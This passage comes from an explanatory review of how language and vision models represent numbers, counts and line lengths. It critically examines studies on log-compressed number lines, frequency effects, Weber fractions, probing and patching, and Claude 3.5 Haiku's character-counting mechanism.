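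Other researchers found quite different exponents. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira, in *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, used a search engine in December 2004 to count the pages containing each number. The counts fell with an exponent of 1.3 for numbers that do not end in zero and 0.5 for powers of ten, and they concluded that no single power law describes all numbers. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, counted number words from 1 to 99 in books in six languages. In English, frequency fell with an exponent of 2.05, very close to 1/n², and numerals written in digits had nearly the same profile. On the simple theory, an exponent of 2.05 would give the numbers from 1 to 10 more than nine-tenths of the scale from 1 to 100.

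Differences in source and range probably explain much of the disagreement. Frequency may fall steeply up to 100 and more slowly after that, and Cacioli's fit covers 900 three-digit numbers but only 99 smaller ones. Meta and Mistral have not published the training text for the models Cacioli measured, so the exponent for that text is unknown.

A better test would replace the power law with the cumulative counts as a candidate scale in the distance-matrix analysis. The counts also include the peaks at round numbers, which Pajot and colleagues found in every language. If frequency sets the spacing, a very common number such as 100 should be unusually far from both 99 and 101. If the network responds to numeral length instead, only the gap between 99 and 100 should be unusually large.

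One view is that small numbers appear more often in text because people need to mention small quantities more often. Pajot and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because people are free to write about any number they like. They explain the frequencies by how easily people can build each number from smaller ones by adding and multiplying, while earlier work by Dehaene gave a role to Weber's law in the human mind. If either account is right, the text a model learns from already reflects human number sense. A compressed scale in a language model would then be partly inherited from human writers, and its resemblance to human and animal scales would be weaker evidence that different systems reach the same solution independently.

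### Learning common values first

A more basic objection is that the derivation depends on noise and a limited range, whereas a trained network has no noise and its hidden states have thousands of dimensions. Without noise, a network could recover a number equally well from a linear scale, a logarithmic one or any other scale that keeps the numbers distinct.

*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the learning process limits how sensitive a network becomes to rare features. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a network's weights in many small steps, each reducing the current error. Common features contribute to more of the error, so the network learns them sooner. Training ends before the network has learned the rare features as well, so it remains more sensitive to the common ones.

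They showed this mathematically for a network that only multiplies its input by a matrix and is trained to reproduce small patches of photographs. The network has enough capacity to copy every patch exactly, but gradient descent learns each component of the images at a rate proportional to its standard deviation in the data. The network would become equally sensitive to all components only after infinite training.

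Experiments with larger networks support the idea. Benjamin and colleagues took three networks trained to recognise objects in photographs and measured how much each layer's activity changed when a striped pattern tilted slightly. All three were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in photographs. Retraining networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees made them more sensitive to slanted lines and less sensitive to horizontal and vertical ones. The change was only partial, because the grid on which some networks sample an image also makes them more sensitive to horizontal and vertical lines. The result for colour was clearer, as shifting every hue in the training images by 90 degrees shifted the network's sensitivity to match.

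Another experiment separated frequency from usefulness. A small network had to name the orientation of a striped pattern. Some orientations appeared more often than others but had less reliable labels, so that each orientation supplied the same total information about its label. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations.

These experiments intervened on the training data, so they are the best evidence that frequency can shape a network's sensitivity without a capacity limit. How far they apply to numbers in text is less certain. A line tilted by 10 degrees looks much like one tilted by 11, but a language model receives "10" and "11" as arbitrary symbols and has to learn from context that they are close in size. The theory also gives no formula linking frequency to spacing outside the simplest networks, so it cannot predict whether the exponent should be 0.227 or 0.01.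 *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) adds that whether such codes persist depends on the network's structure.

How often facts appear in training text affects how language models represent them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. The more often the two names appeared together in the training text, the better a linear map captured the relation, with a correlation of 0.82. Once the pairs had appeared often enough, the map worked very well at any stage of training. This fits the idea that exposure drives learning, though the study examined the form of a relation, not the spacing of values along a scale.

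### Different texts, different number lines

The most direct evidence about numbers comes from a study by Awad and colleagues, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They counted how often each whole number from 0 to 10,000 appeared in four training corpora and fitted a power law to the counts from each corpus. They then used the main PCA axis to measure the scaling-rate index in nine base models trained on those corpora. Models whose training text contained relatively more large numbers had less compressed number lines, and models with less compressed number lines compared numbers more accurately.

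Both efficient coding and the learning account predict this direction. However, the nine models are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only four corpora and so only four frequency exponents. If the exponents were unrelated to compression, the four corpora would still fall in the predicted order one time in 24. The corpora presumably also differ in other ways, such as how much computer code or mathematics they contain. Efficient coding more precisely predicts that the index should equal 10^(1−a), which could be tested on the same data. The index should be 2.0 for a corpus with an exponent of 0.7 and 0.8 for one with an exponent of 1.1.

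The study also bears on a rival explanation. Zhou, Fu and colleagues, in *FoNE*, say that the input embeddings of numbers mainly reflect how often the numbers occur. If frequency follows a power law, then

log frequency = constant − a · log n.

A network that recorded only the logarithm of each token's frequency would therefore place numbers on a logarithmic scale, whatever the value of a. This would explain an exponent near 0 better than efficient coding does. But the spacing along such an axis would always give an index of 1, whereas Awad and colleagues found that the index varies with the training text. Cacioli also found that nouns matched to the numbers in frequency did not line up by frequency, which is further evidence against this explanation.

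Neither Cacioli nor Awad and colleagues changed the frequencies of numbers and retrained a model, so the evidence is only correlational, as Cacioli acknowledges. Fu and colleagues came closest when they replaced the numbers in a training text at random, but they kept the frequencies the same and destroyed the contexts. The missing experiment would change the frequencies and keep the contexts. Researchers could select intact passages so that the numbers in them follow exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, then train a small model on each set. Efficient coding predicts indices of 3.16, 1 and 0.32, differences large enough to detect easily.

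### Precision and scatter

Cacioli also tested directly whether the models represent small numbers more precisely than large ones. Cacioli measured precision as 1 divided by the distance between the hidden states of neighbouring test numbers, and predicted that it would fall as the numbers grew. It did at 31 of 33 layers in Llama, but not in Mistral, and at none of 29 layers in Qwen.

This test provides little evidence about efficient coding. States that are further apart are easier to tell apart, so the inverse of distance measures crowding, not precision. The test numbers are also unevenly spaced on a natural-log scale, with steps of 0.69 from 1 to 2, 0.11 from 9 to 10, 0.41 from 10 to 15, and 0.36 from 700 to 1,000. A perfectly logarithmic network would therefore show a zigzag instead of a steady trend.

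In the April 2026 follow-up on noise, Cacioli measured how much the hidden states for each number varied across five sentences. The variation fell as the numbers grew, at all 16 layers in all three models. It was also greater for numbers that are more common in web text, with a rank correlation of about .84. Cacioli suggests that the network learns to represent small numbers differently in each kind of sentence because they occur in more kinds than large numbers do.

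Cacioli calls this the reverse of scalar variability, but constant noise on a logarithmic scale is enough to produce Weber's law, and the scatter was close to constant. The fitted exponents of −0.03 to −0.05 imply that the scatter fell by 19% to 27% between 1 and 1,000, more than the 10% to 15% stated in the paper. After Cacioli subtracted the average effect of each sentence, it fell by only 3% to 6%.

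Along the main axis, the scatter fell more steeply as numbers grew, which brings the models closer to efficient coding. Under that theory, sensitivity (the slope divided by the noise) should match frequency and therefore fall as n^(−0.773). A logarithmic scale with constant noise gives n^(−1). Using the scatter along the main axis as the noise gives exponents of about −0.79 for Mistral, −0.81 for the instruction-tuned Llama and −0.92 for the base version. Small numbers have more scatter, but they are also much further apart, so the network still separates them better than large ones.

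The agreement may be a coincidence, because scatter across five sentences is a poor measure of noise. Noise is random variation that later computation cannot remove, but the same sentence always produces the same hidden state, so a later layer with access to the sentence could correct for its effect. Some of the scatter may be information the network needs, such as whether "7" is a quantity or a label. A standard deviation estimated from five values is also typically wrong by about a third.

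The 48 negative results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Cacioli calculates that the probability of such a run occurring by chance is below 10^(−14), but this treats neighbouring layers as independent tests. Two of the three models are also versions of the same Llama model, and all three received the same numbers in the same sentences.

The correlation of .84 also cannot separate frequency from magnitude, because small numbers are more common. Round numbers could help separate the two. Writers use 100 more often than 98 or 102, although the three are almost equal in size. If frequency controls the scatter, 100 should have more scatter than 98 or 102.

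## Do models use the scale when they compare numbers?

If a network compares numbers on its compressed scale rather than digit by digit, it should show the distance and size effects found in people. Close numbers should be harder to compare than distant ones, and 8 and 9 should be harder to compare than 2 and 3.

### Distance, size and ratio effects

Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for these patterns in six small models, including BERT and GPT-2, with 110 to 140 million parameters each. They measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states for the numbers 1 to 9 and assumed that more similar states would take longer to tell apart. They never asked a model to compare two numbers.

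To test for a distance effect, they averaged the similarities of all pairs with the same difference and fitted a straight line to the eight averages. The mean R² was 0.950. To test for a size effect, they plotted similarity against the smaller number of each pair, and R² was 0.654 overall and 0.842 for digits. For the ratio effect, they fitted an exponential curve, with an R² of 0.789. They concluded that models can learn human-like distance and ratio effects from text alone.

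These fits are weak evidence about whether the scale is compressed. If similarity fell steadily with distance along the scale, the distance test would give an R² of 1.00 for an evenly spaced scale and 0.99 for a logarithmic one. The size test would favour even spacing, with 1.00 against 0.88 for a logarithmic scale. This is because the average difference between a number and its larger partners shrinks in a straight line, from 4.5 for the number 1, which is paired with 2 to 9, to 1 for the number 8, which is paired only with 9. A more direct check arranged the nine numbers along the single line that best preserved their distances. Their positions correlated with the logarithms at only 0.56 on average, and 2 and 9 were the furthest out of place.

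Later researchers looked at models' answers. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 was more confident about which of two animals is larger when their sizes differed more. With plain numbers, GPT-3 was so certain of the right answer that no such effect could appear. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) covers 22 language models and five dimensions of comparison. When the models relied on knowledge from training, accuracy was higher for items six steps apart than for neighbours in 82 of 110 combinations of model and dimension. When they had to learn the order from the prompt, 15 of the 22 models did worse at the larger distance. We wouldn't expect that reversal if the models placed the items on a number line. It would make sense if they linked neighbouring items one at a time, since a longer chain has more chances for error.

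### "Three dozen" or "twenty-eight"?

On Cacioli's mixed-format questions, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", Qwen was right 83.9% of the time, Llama 78.5% and Mistral 74.8%.

| Model | Weber fraction | 95% interval | Better predictor of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 | Ratio |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 | Ratio |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.53 | not reported | Difference |

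Cacioli points out that the Weber fractions for Qwen and Llama fall within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25. But the intervals around them are too wide to support much of a comparison with people. Qwen's interval is consistent both with noticing a 4% difference and with needing one number to be more than double the other.

The evidence that ratio matters is better. Llama's answers were about 43 times as probable under a curve based on the ratio as under one based on the difference, and Qwen's were about 190 times as probable. But Mistral's answers were about 420 times as probable under the difference curve as under the ratio curve. These figures probably overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat the questions as independent even though they reuse the same five base magnitudes.

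Llama's curve also has the wrong shape for Weber's law, so a single Weber fraction describes it poorly. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would be right 57% of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and practically always at a ratio of 3. Llama's accuracy rose only from 75% to 89% over the same range. Noise on the scale can't explain its 27 errors in 250 questions at a ratio of 3, because those numbers were too far apart. Llama may have misread some of the expressions or favoured one answer position.

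Cacioli interprets Mistral's results as a broken readout: the scale is intact, but the model cannot get from it to an answer. The main evidence is a control task with ordinary digits, such as 47 against 83, on which Mistral scored 50.0% because it favoured one position. But on the questions prepared for patching in the same paper, Llama and Mistral both compared digits correctly at least 97% of the time. Mistral also scored 86.3% when a short passage mentioned the two quantities, and its accuracy there did depend on their ratio. A model with a broken readout could not do this, so it is more likely that Mistral handled one prompt badly. Cacioli's original prompt, which lacked the labels A and B, had also produced 50% accuracy and a position bias.

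The same caution applies to the claim that instruction tuning enables the readout. The base version of Llama scored 50% on the mixed-format task, although its spacing was equally compressed. But base models are trained to continue text, so the low score may reflect the request to pick A or B. Sasaki and colleagues ended their questions with "The answer is", and five base models compared quantities well above chance.

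### Durations, distances and mixed units

Llama and Mistral performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, answering between 47% and 50% of questions correctly, even though the distances between their hidden states were log-compressive for both. Cacioli calls this geometry without competence. The questions used everyday units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", so a model that could compare magnitudes could still fail because it did not convert the units.

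Cacioli had anticipated this problem and registered a plan to switch to a single unit if equal quantities in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", had dissimilar hidden states. The hidden states were dissimilar, but Cacioli never ran the single-unit test, reasoning that both models were at chance anyway. That reasoning is circular, because the test was meant to find out why they were at chance.

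Experiments by Sasaki and colleagues show that a model can compare quantities correctly even when their units differ. In one test, accuracy was 75% to 79% when the two quantities differed by less than a factor of 1.6, 87% to 88% for factors of 1.6 to 3.2, and 100% beyond a factor of 10. Sasaki and colleagues argue that this pattern comes from something cruder than a common scale of length or mass, although it looks like a ratio effect on such a scale.

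A model could decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer by converting both to metres, or by combining two separate clues. The numeral 110 is 92 times as large as 1.2, which favours the first quantity, and a metre is 100 times as long as a centimetre, which favours the second. In base-10 logarithms the clues are 1.96 and −2, and their sum, −0.04, correctly favours 1.2 m. If the model registers each clue only roughly, the two cancel out and it may answer wrongly. The clues rarely cancel when one quantity is vastly larger, so accuracy rises with the ratio between the quantities, even though a model using this method never places them on a common scale.

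They tested this by predicting how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer. For lengths within a factor of 1.6 of each other, the true ratio explained only 2% of the variation in preference. Two yes-or-no clues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The 76% is the stronger evidence, because the clues should not affect a model that converts units accurately. The true ratio hardly varies within this group, so it could not have explained much of the variation anyway.

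Sasaki and colleagues also replaced parts of the model's hidden states with parts taken from other questions. They trained the replacement to target either the two clues or the two lengths on a common scale, and checked whether the answer changed as each account predicted. The answer changed as predicted 89% of the time for the clues and 81% for the common scale, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was higher for the clues in every model tested, but 81% is high enough that Qwen may also represent lengths on a common scale. Sasaki and colleagues do not rule out that a model combines exact conversion with rough clues.

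A ratio effect in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the model uses an internal scale to compare magnitudes. Cacioli's mixed-format questions allow the same alternative explanation, because "three dozen" also combines a numeral with a unit.

### Pushing Llama along the scale

Patching tests the link between scale and answer more directly. Cacioli pushed the hidden states along the magnitude direction during 200 of the mixed-format questions. At layer 5 of Llama's 32 layers, where the logarithmic spacing is only moderately clear, the push changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a push in a random direction. The effect varied steadily with the strength of the push. At layer 23, where the spacing is clearest, the push had little more effect than a random one. Cacioli concludes that the model uses the early representation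 for comparison and not the late one.

The size of the late effect is uncertain because the paper gives two values for it. One is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, which is about a twenty-eighth of the early effect. The other is 0.011, compared with 0.009 for a random direction. That is two-fifths of the early effect, which is hard to describe as absent. In both versions, the magnitude direction has only about 1.2 times the effect of random ones, so the lack of an effect specific to that direction in Llama holds whichever value is right.

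Mistral provides less support for the contrast. The magnitude direction had 2.9 times the effect of a random direction at Mistral's early layer and 2.3 times at the layer with the clearest spacing. Both effects were small, at 1.1 and 0.1 percentage points.

A late push might also fail because the final token has already collected information from the earlier tokens, so a change to the number's own hidden state may no longer reach the answer. In Qwen3-4B-Base, Sasaki and colleagues had the most influence when they intervened at the last token of the second quantity, where their success rate rose from 88% at layer 8 to 94% at layer 16. Zhu and colleagues also changed Mistral's sums with pushes at its middle layers. Cacioli's result may therefore depend more on when Llama uses the number than on which version of the scale it uses.

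### Known to the probe, missing from the answer

Probes show whether a hidden state contains information about magnitude, and patching shows whether the model uses it. The model's answer may still not reflect that information. Yuchi and colleagues found the most striking gap between the information in hidden states and the model's answers when they asked questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger.

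They trained linear probes on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes for log₂ n were fairly precise on these artificial questions, with a median error of 2.3% for Mistral-7B, as noted above. But comparing the probes' estimates of two numbers was no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15%.

A different probe did much better. It used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict only which number was larger, and it was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the same models had to write the answer after seeing one worked example, they were right 50% to 70% of the time.

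| Model | Probe | Written answer, one example | After fine-tuning | With probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
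| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |

The probe could succeed without a magnitude scale. Yuchi and colleagues generated an equal number of pairs for each length from two to nine digits, which suggests that both numbers in a pair had the same length. If so, a rule that compared only their first digits would be right about 94% of the time. That would match the probes' accuracy for Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 but fall short of it for Qwen3 and Llama-2, whose probes must have used later digits or something closer to true magnitude.

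The gap between the probe and written-answer columns is also partly due to training, since the probe learned from 8,000 labelled comparisons and the model was given only one example. Llama-2 copied the position of the correct answer in that example. When the researchers swapped the order of the two numbers in the example, Llama-2 switched to the other position throughout. Giving the models five examples in which the correct answer's position alternated improved every model and removed this bias in Llama-2 and Mistral. Even then, the small models were near chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%.

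Fine-tuning the models on the same 8,000 comparisons raised the average accuracy of their written answers from 57% to 92%, close to the probes' average of 96%. So once the models had learned the task, they could use most of the information that was missing from their earlier answers.

Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with an additional objective, the probe loss, which rewarded hidden states from which a probe could tell which number was larger. Their average accuracy rose to 95%, although one DeepSeek model gained 11 points and Llama-3.1 got slightly worse. They take this as evidence that better internal representations cause better answers. The improvement doesn't show that the magnitude scale had been limiting accuracy, because the probe loss trained the hidden states to contain the answer itself. Rewarding hidden states that encoded log₂ n more accurately brought no improvement,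 but the probes were already so accurate on these questions that there was little to gain.

Larger models did better without any fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 scored 94% and GPT-4.1-mini 92%. Both made mistakes at all ratios, but most often when the numbers were close. When the numbers differed by less than about 7%, both were still right 75% to 85% of the time, which is finer discrimination than a Weber fraction of 0.20 allows.

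But the written answers did not fully obey Weber's law either. Across the models, the answers generally became less accurate as the numbers grew larger or had more digits, while the probes did not. This suggests that the models have trouble reading or writing long numerals. Yuchi and colleagues did not change the hidden states during a comparison, and they say that their probes show how the models represent numbers, not whether the models use those representations.

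### Newer models, with and without reasoning

The strongest models now make too few mistakes on plain numbers for researchers to estimate a Weber fraction. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) considered comparing two numbers nearly solved, so they gave eight large models lists of two to five numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models had to find the largest or smallest number, sort the list, or say which lettered interval contained a given number. Some models did the tasks both with little or no reasoning and with as much reasoning as possible.

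| Model | Reasoning | Largest or smallest | Sorting | Interval | Tokens per interval question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 98.8% | 98.4% | 92.4% | 15 |
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 514 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | None | 99.8% | 99.6% | 81.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Maximal | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 1,490 |
| Qwen3 235B | None | 95.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | Maximal | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 1,379 |
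| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 99.4% | 95.6% | 76.0% | 7 |

DeepSeek's results suggest that a model can compare numbers correctly and still report the wrong answer. Without reasoning, it sorted almost every list correctly, so it could compare the numbers, but it chose the wrong interval almost one time in five. Those errors probably arose when it turned its comparisons into a letter answer, and reasoning removed nearly all of them.

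Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a wider set of basic number tasks. With a high reasoning setting, which used about 21 times as many tokens, Gemini 3 improved by 29 percentage points on calculation with unusually long numbers, but by only 9 on a group of tasks that included comparison, rounding and counting digits. How long a number each model could handle also depended on the format. Claude stayed at least 90% accurate when comparing much longer decimals than the other two could manage, while GPT-5.4 did well on whole numbers. Ni attributes such differences to how the models split numbers into tokens, although the models differ in many other ways. If the models compare numerals piece by piece, we would expect their limits to depend on length and format, as they did here.

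Neither Ni nor Kreitner and colleagues break down accuracy by ratio, so their results cannot show whether a small ratio effect remains. When a model reasons in writing, the effect might appear in the amount of reasoning instead of the error rate. Sasaki and colleagues give two examples from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. When asked to compare 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and compared the digits. When asked to compare 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also converted units, but then wrote that the second was a tiny fraction of a millimetre and the first "way larger".

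*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* measures difficulty by the amount of reasoning a model needs. For orders learned from the prompt, 15 of 17 models needed a larger reasoning budget to compare items six steps apart than to compare neighbours. If the models were comparing positions on a number line, the distant items should have needed less reasoning. Plotting reasoning tokens against the ratio between pairs of ordinary numbers would give the closest equivalent of the response times that Moyer and Landauer recorded in people.

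## How do networks represent counts and lengths that they must estimate?

A network can compare the written numbers "47" and "83" by their digits, but to estimate the number of apples in a picture or the length of a line of text, it has to combine many pieces of input. In people, Weber's law is clearest for this kind of estimate, such as judging the number of dots at a glance.

### Number-selective units in vision networks

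Researchers first looked for a sense of number in networks that process pictures. *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2025) describes early work on small networks that learned to reconstruct images with different numbers of items. These networks developed a rudimentary number sense without any training on number.

Later studies tested networks with methods that neuroscientists use on monkeys. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* showed pictures of zero to four dots to a network trained to recognise objects. Of the 37,632 units in its last feature layer (a unit is the network's counterpart of a neuron), 3,939 responded to number, and their responses did not differ significantly between three styles of picture. Each responded most strongly to one number of dots and less to numbers further from it.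 At the study's significance threshold of 0.01, chance would produce at most about 376 such units.

These curves resemble the ones Nieder and Miller recorded in monkeys, but they provide little evidence about whether the scale is logarithmic. A range of four dots is very short, and some units responded most strongly to the empty picture, although a logarithmic scale cannot include zero.

Number-selective units can appear without training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each layer of AlexNet, an object-recognition network, and still found units tuned to number in pictures of 1 to 30 dots. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* summarises a likely reason: adding units whose activity rises with number to units whose activity falls can produce a tuned unit.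 Suppose one unit responds to one, two, three, four and five dots with activity of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and another with 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Their sum is 4, 5, 6, 5 and 4, which peaks at three dots. More dots usually mean more edges and more ink, so a network can easily contain rising and falling units. Finding number-selective units therefore doesn't show that a network has learned about number or can report how many objects are in a picture.

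### Counting objects in pictures

Testolin and colleagues tested how well seven vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text, can name the number of objects in a picture. The pictures showed one to ten apples, people, butterflies, dots or clip-art shapes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the right number 89% of the time, GPT-4V 74% and Gemini Pro 60%. Testolin and colleagues conclude that the models cannot count, because none went beyond the level of children who reliably know the numbers up to four. That conclusion seems too strong for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Even if it made no mistakes up to four, an overall accuracy of 89% means that it was right on about 82% of the pictures with five to ten objects.

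They also compared the models' errors with those of an idealised human who is always right up to four and whose estimates of larger numbers have a standard deviation of 15% of the true number. For Qwen, GPT-4V and Gemini, the correlation between the two patterns of answers was between 0.89 and 0.93. These correlations are weaker evidence of human-like errors than they appear, because the idealised human gives the correct number more often than any other, so even a perfect counter would reach about 0.82. Gemini had the highest correlation, and its accuracy of 60% happens to be close to the idealised human's 62%.

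A wider range of numbers gives a better test of Weber's law. For the *NumerosityVLM* benchmark, Fu and colleagues made 10,800 pictures of up to 100 objects and asked each model to choose the number from 12 options: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. Above four, neighbouring options differ by roughly similar ratios, so an observer who follows Weber's law should find the large numbers about as easy as the medium ones. The table compares the accuracy of the four best models with that expected of Testolin and colleagues' idealised human.

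| Number of objects | Four best models | Idealised human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 95% | 100% |
| 5 to 18 | 86% | about 80% |
| 29 to 100 | 52% | about 85% |

As the numbers got larger, the models' average error grew from 4% of the true number to 17%. Under Weber's law, that percentage would stay roughly constant, so noise that grows in proportion to the number can't be the only thing limiting the models.

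Fu and colleagues also report that all the models undercounted above 50. Only two of the test numbers, 74 and 100, were above 50, and at 100 every mistake had to be an undercount because there was no higher option. The result for 74 is better evidence, though a fair test would offer options well above 100.

The pictures included controls for cues that usually vary with number. In one condition, the total area of the objects stayed the same, so pictures with more objects had smaller ones. The four best models improved by about one percentage point, but the three weaker ones improved from 20% to 32%. The size of a single object reveals the number in these pictures, and the weaker models may have used that cue instead of counting.

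Fu and colleagues then trained linear probes on each layer to find out where the models go wrong. In strong and weak models alike, the probes could recover the number from early layers of the part that processes the picture. Only the weak models lost this information later, in the language part. This suggests that the weak models encode the number but fail to read it out. However, the probes were trained on pictures of equal-sized dots, in which 40 dots cover exactly twice the area of 20, so they may have measured the total area of the dots instead of their number.

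The training data may also explain why networks have trouble with large numbers. Testolin and colleagues counted mentions of objects in the captions of two large image collections and found that larger numbers appear less often, roughly following a power law, though round numbers such as 10 and 20 get extra mentions. Captions also sometimes give numbers that don't match the picture. Rarity can't fully explain the trouble, however, because small networks trained on simple shapes develop a number sense even when large numbers are as common as small ones.

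### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Counting characters in text is a more natural task for a language model, and researchers understand the mechanism far better. Emails, source code and old scanned articles often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line ends, a model needs a count of the characters already in it, but the model receives tokens, not characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They re-wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually put the line breaks in the right places.

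One of their prompts has a maximum line width of 50 characters. Its last line describes a chemical element and ends with "also called", at 42 characters. If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 characters and the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the correct next token is a line break. To choose correctly, the model has to combine the number of characters in the current line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

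The count comes from attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Five heads in the first layer make a rough estimate. Each attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Together they compute something like the number of tokens times the average token length, about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Their estimate has an R² of 0.93, which heads in the second layer raise to 0.97.

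Gurnee and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find ten features that track the character count. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges overlap, so usually two features are active at once. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The ranges widen as the count grows, which they compare to the way animal brains represent number.

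When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe still recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the counts don't lie along a straight line. The curve lets the model keep neighbouring counts apart without the very long hidden states that a straight scale would require for large counts.

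It also makes subtraction easy. Consider a simplified version in which the counts are evenly spaced around a circle of T characters, with count i at an angle of 2πi/T, and the line widths lie on a second circle in the same way. A head can rotate the first circle forward by e characters. The match between count i and width k is then

cos(2π(k − i − e)/T),

which is greatest when exactly e characters remain, whatever the width of the line. On a single straight axis, the head could only multiply the two values, and the product would keep growing without a peak to mark the end of the line.

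Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. A single head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17, but several heads with different rotations together distinguish all the relevant distances. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary scored a randomly chosen line break higher than a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

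### Why the character scale is nearly even

The features for character count widen as the count grows, which resembles Weber's law. But the task depends on the difference between the count and the line width, and a logarithmic scale represents ratios. On a logarithmic curve, a shift that matched a count of 42 with a width of 50 would also match 126 with 150. The model would respond when the line was 84% full, with 8 characters left in the first case and 24 in the second.

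The measurements also suggest that the scale is nearly even. Gurnee and colleagues fitted the curve with regular waves, which assume even spacing, and these captured at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible axes. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested the spacing more directly. It projected the average state for each count onto two axes, where the states form a loop, and measured how the angle changed with the count. A straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in angle in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and for 93% in Gemma-2-9B. If the angle had followed the logarithm of the count, a straight line would have accounted for only about 79%. A logarithmic scale therefore seems unlikely, although some compression could remain because angles are not distances.

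Efficient coding can explain why networks represent character counts differently from written numbers. A line reaches 60 characters only after passing through every smaller count, so counts up to the usual line width occur about equally often. The theory predicts that equally common values are evenly spaced, so character counts should be compressed only beyond the widths at which many lines end.

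The features may then widen because of noise. If each token adds a small independent error to the count, the total error grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so it doubles between 25 and 100 characters. Under Weber's law it would quadruple. Gurnee and colleagues do not report how fast the features widen, so their results don't show whether the error doubles or quadruples, but anyone with the feature curves could measure the rate.

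### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count directions from the hidden states in one early layer. This made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its other predictions, and removing random directions did little. They also changed the model's count for the "aluminum" prompt by replacing the average state for 42 characters with the average for another count. The probability of a line break changed accordingly, even when they changed only the six dimensions of the curve. This is stronger causal evidence than exists for the logarithmic scale of written numbers, because the researchers could set the count to a chosen value and the model's prediction changed to match.

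They then used the mechanism to construct an illusion. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in a common format for recording changes to code. In that format, it makes sense to start counting after the marker. When the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break. When asked to compare two lengths directly, the model also answered as if the text began after the "@@".

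To test whether any odd pair of characters would have the same effect, they tried 180 pairs. Most only moderately reduced the probability of a line break, which was originally 0.79. A few were much more disruptive, and most of these were also code symbols, such as ">>" and "}}". The pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. That correlation supports the explanation, although the researchers didn't test whether blocking the heads' attention to the symbols removed the illusion.

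### The curve in open models

T-Tech repeated the measurements on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. In the table, "Three axes" is the share of variation among the average states that the first three principal components capture.

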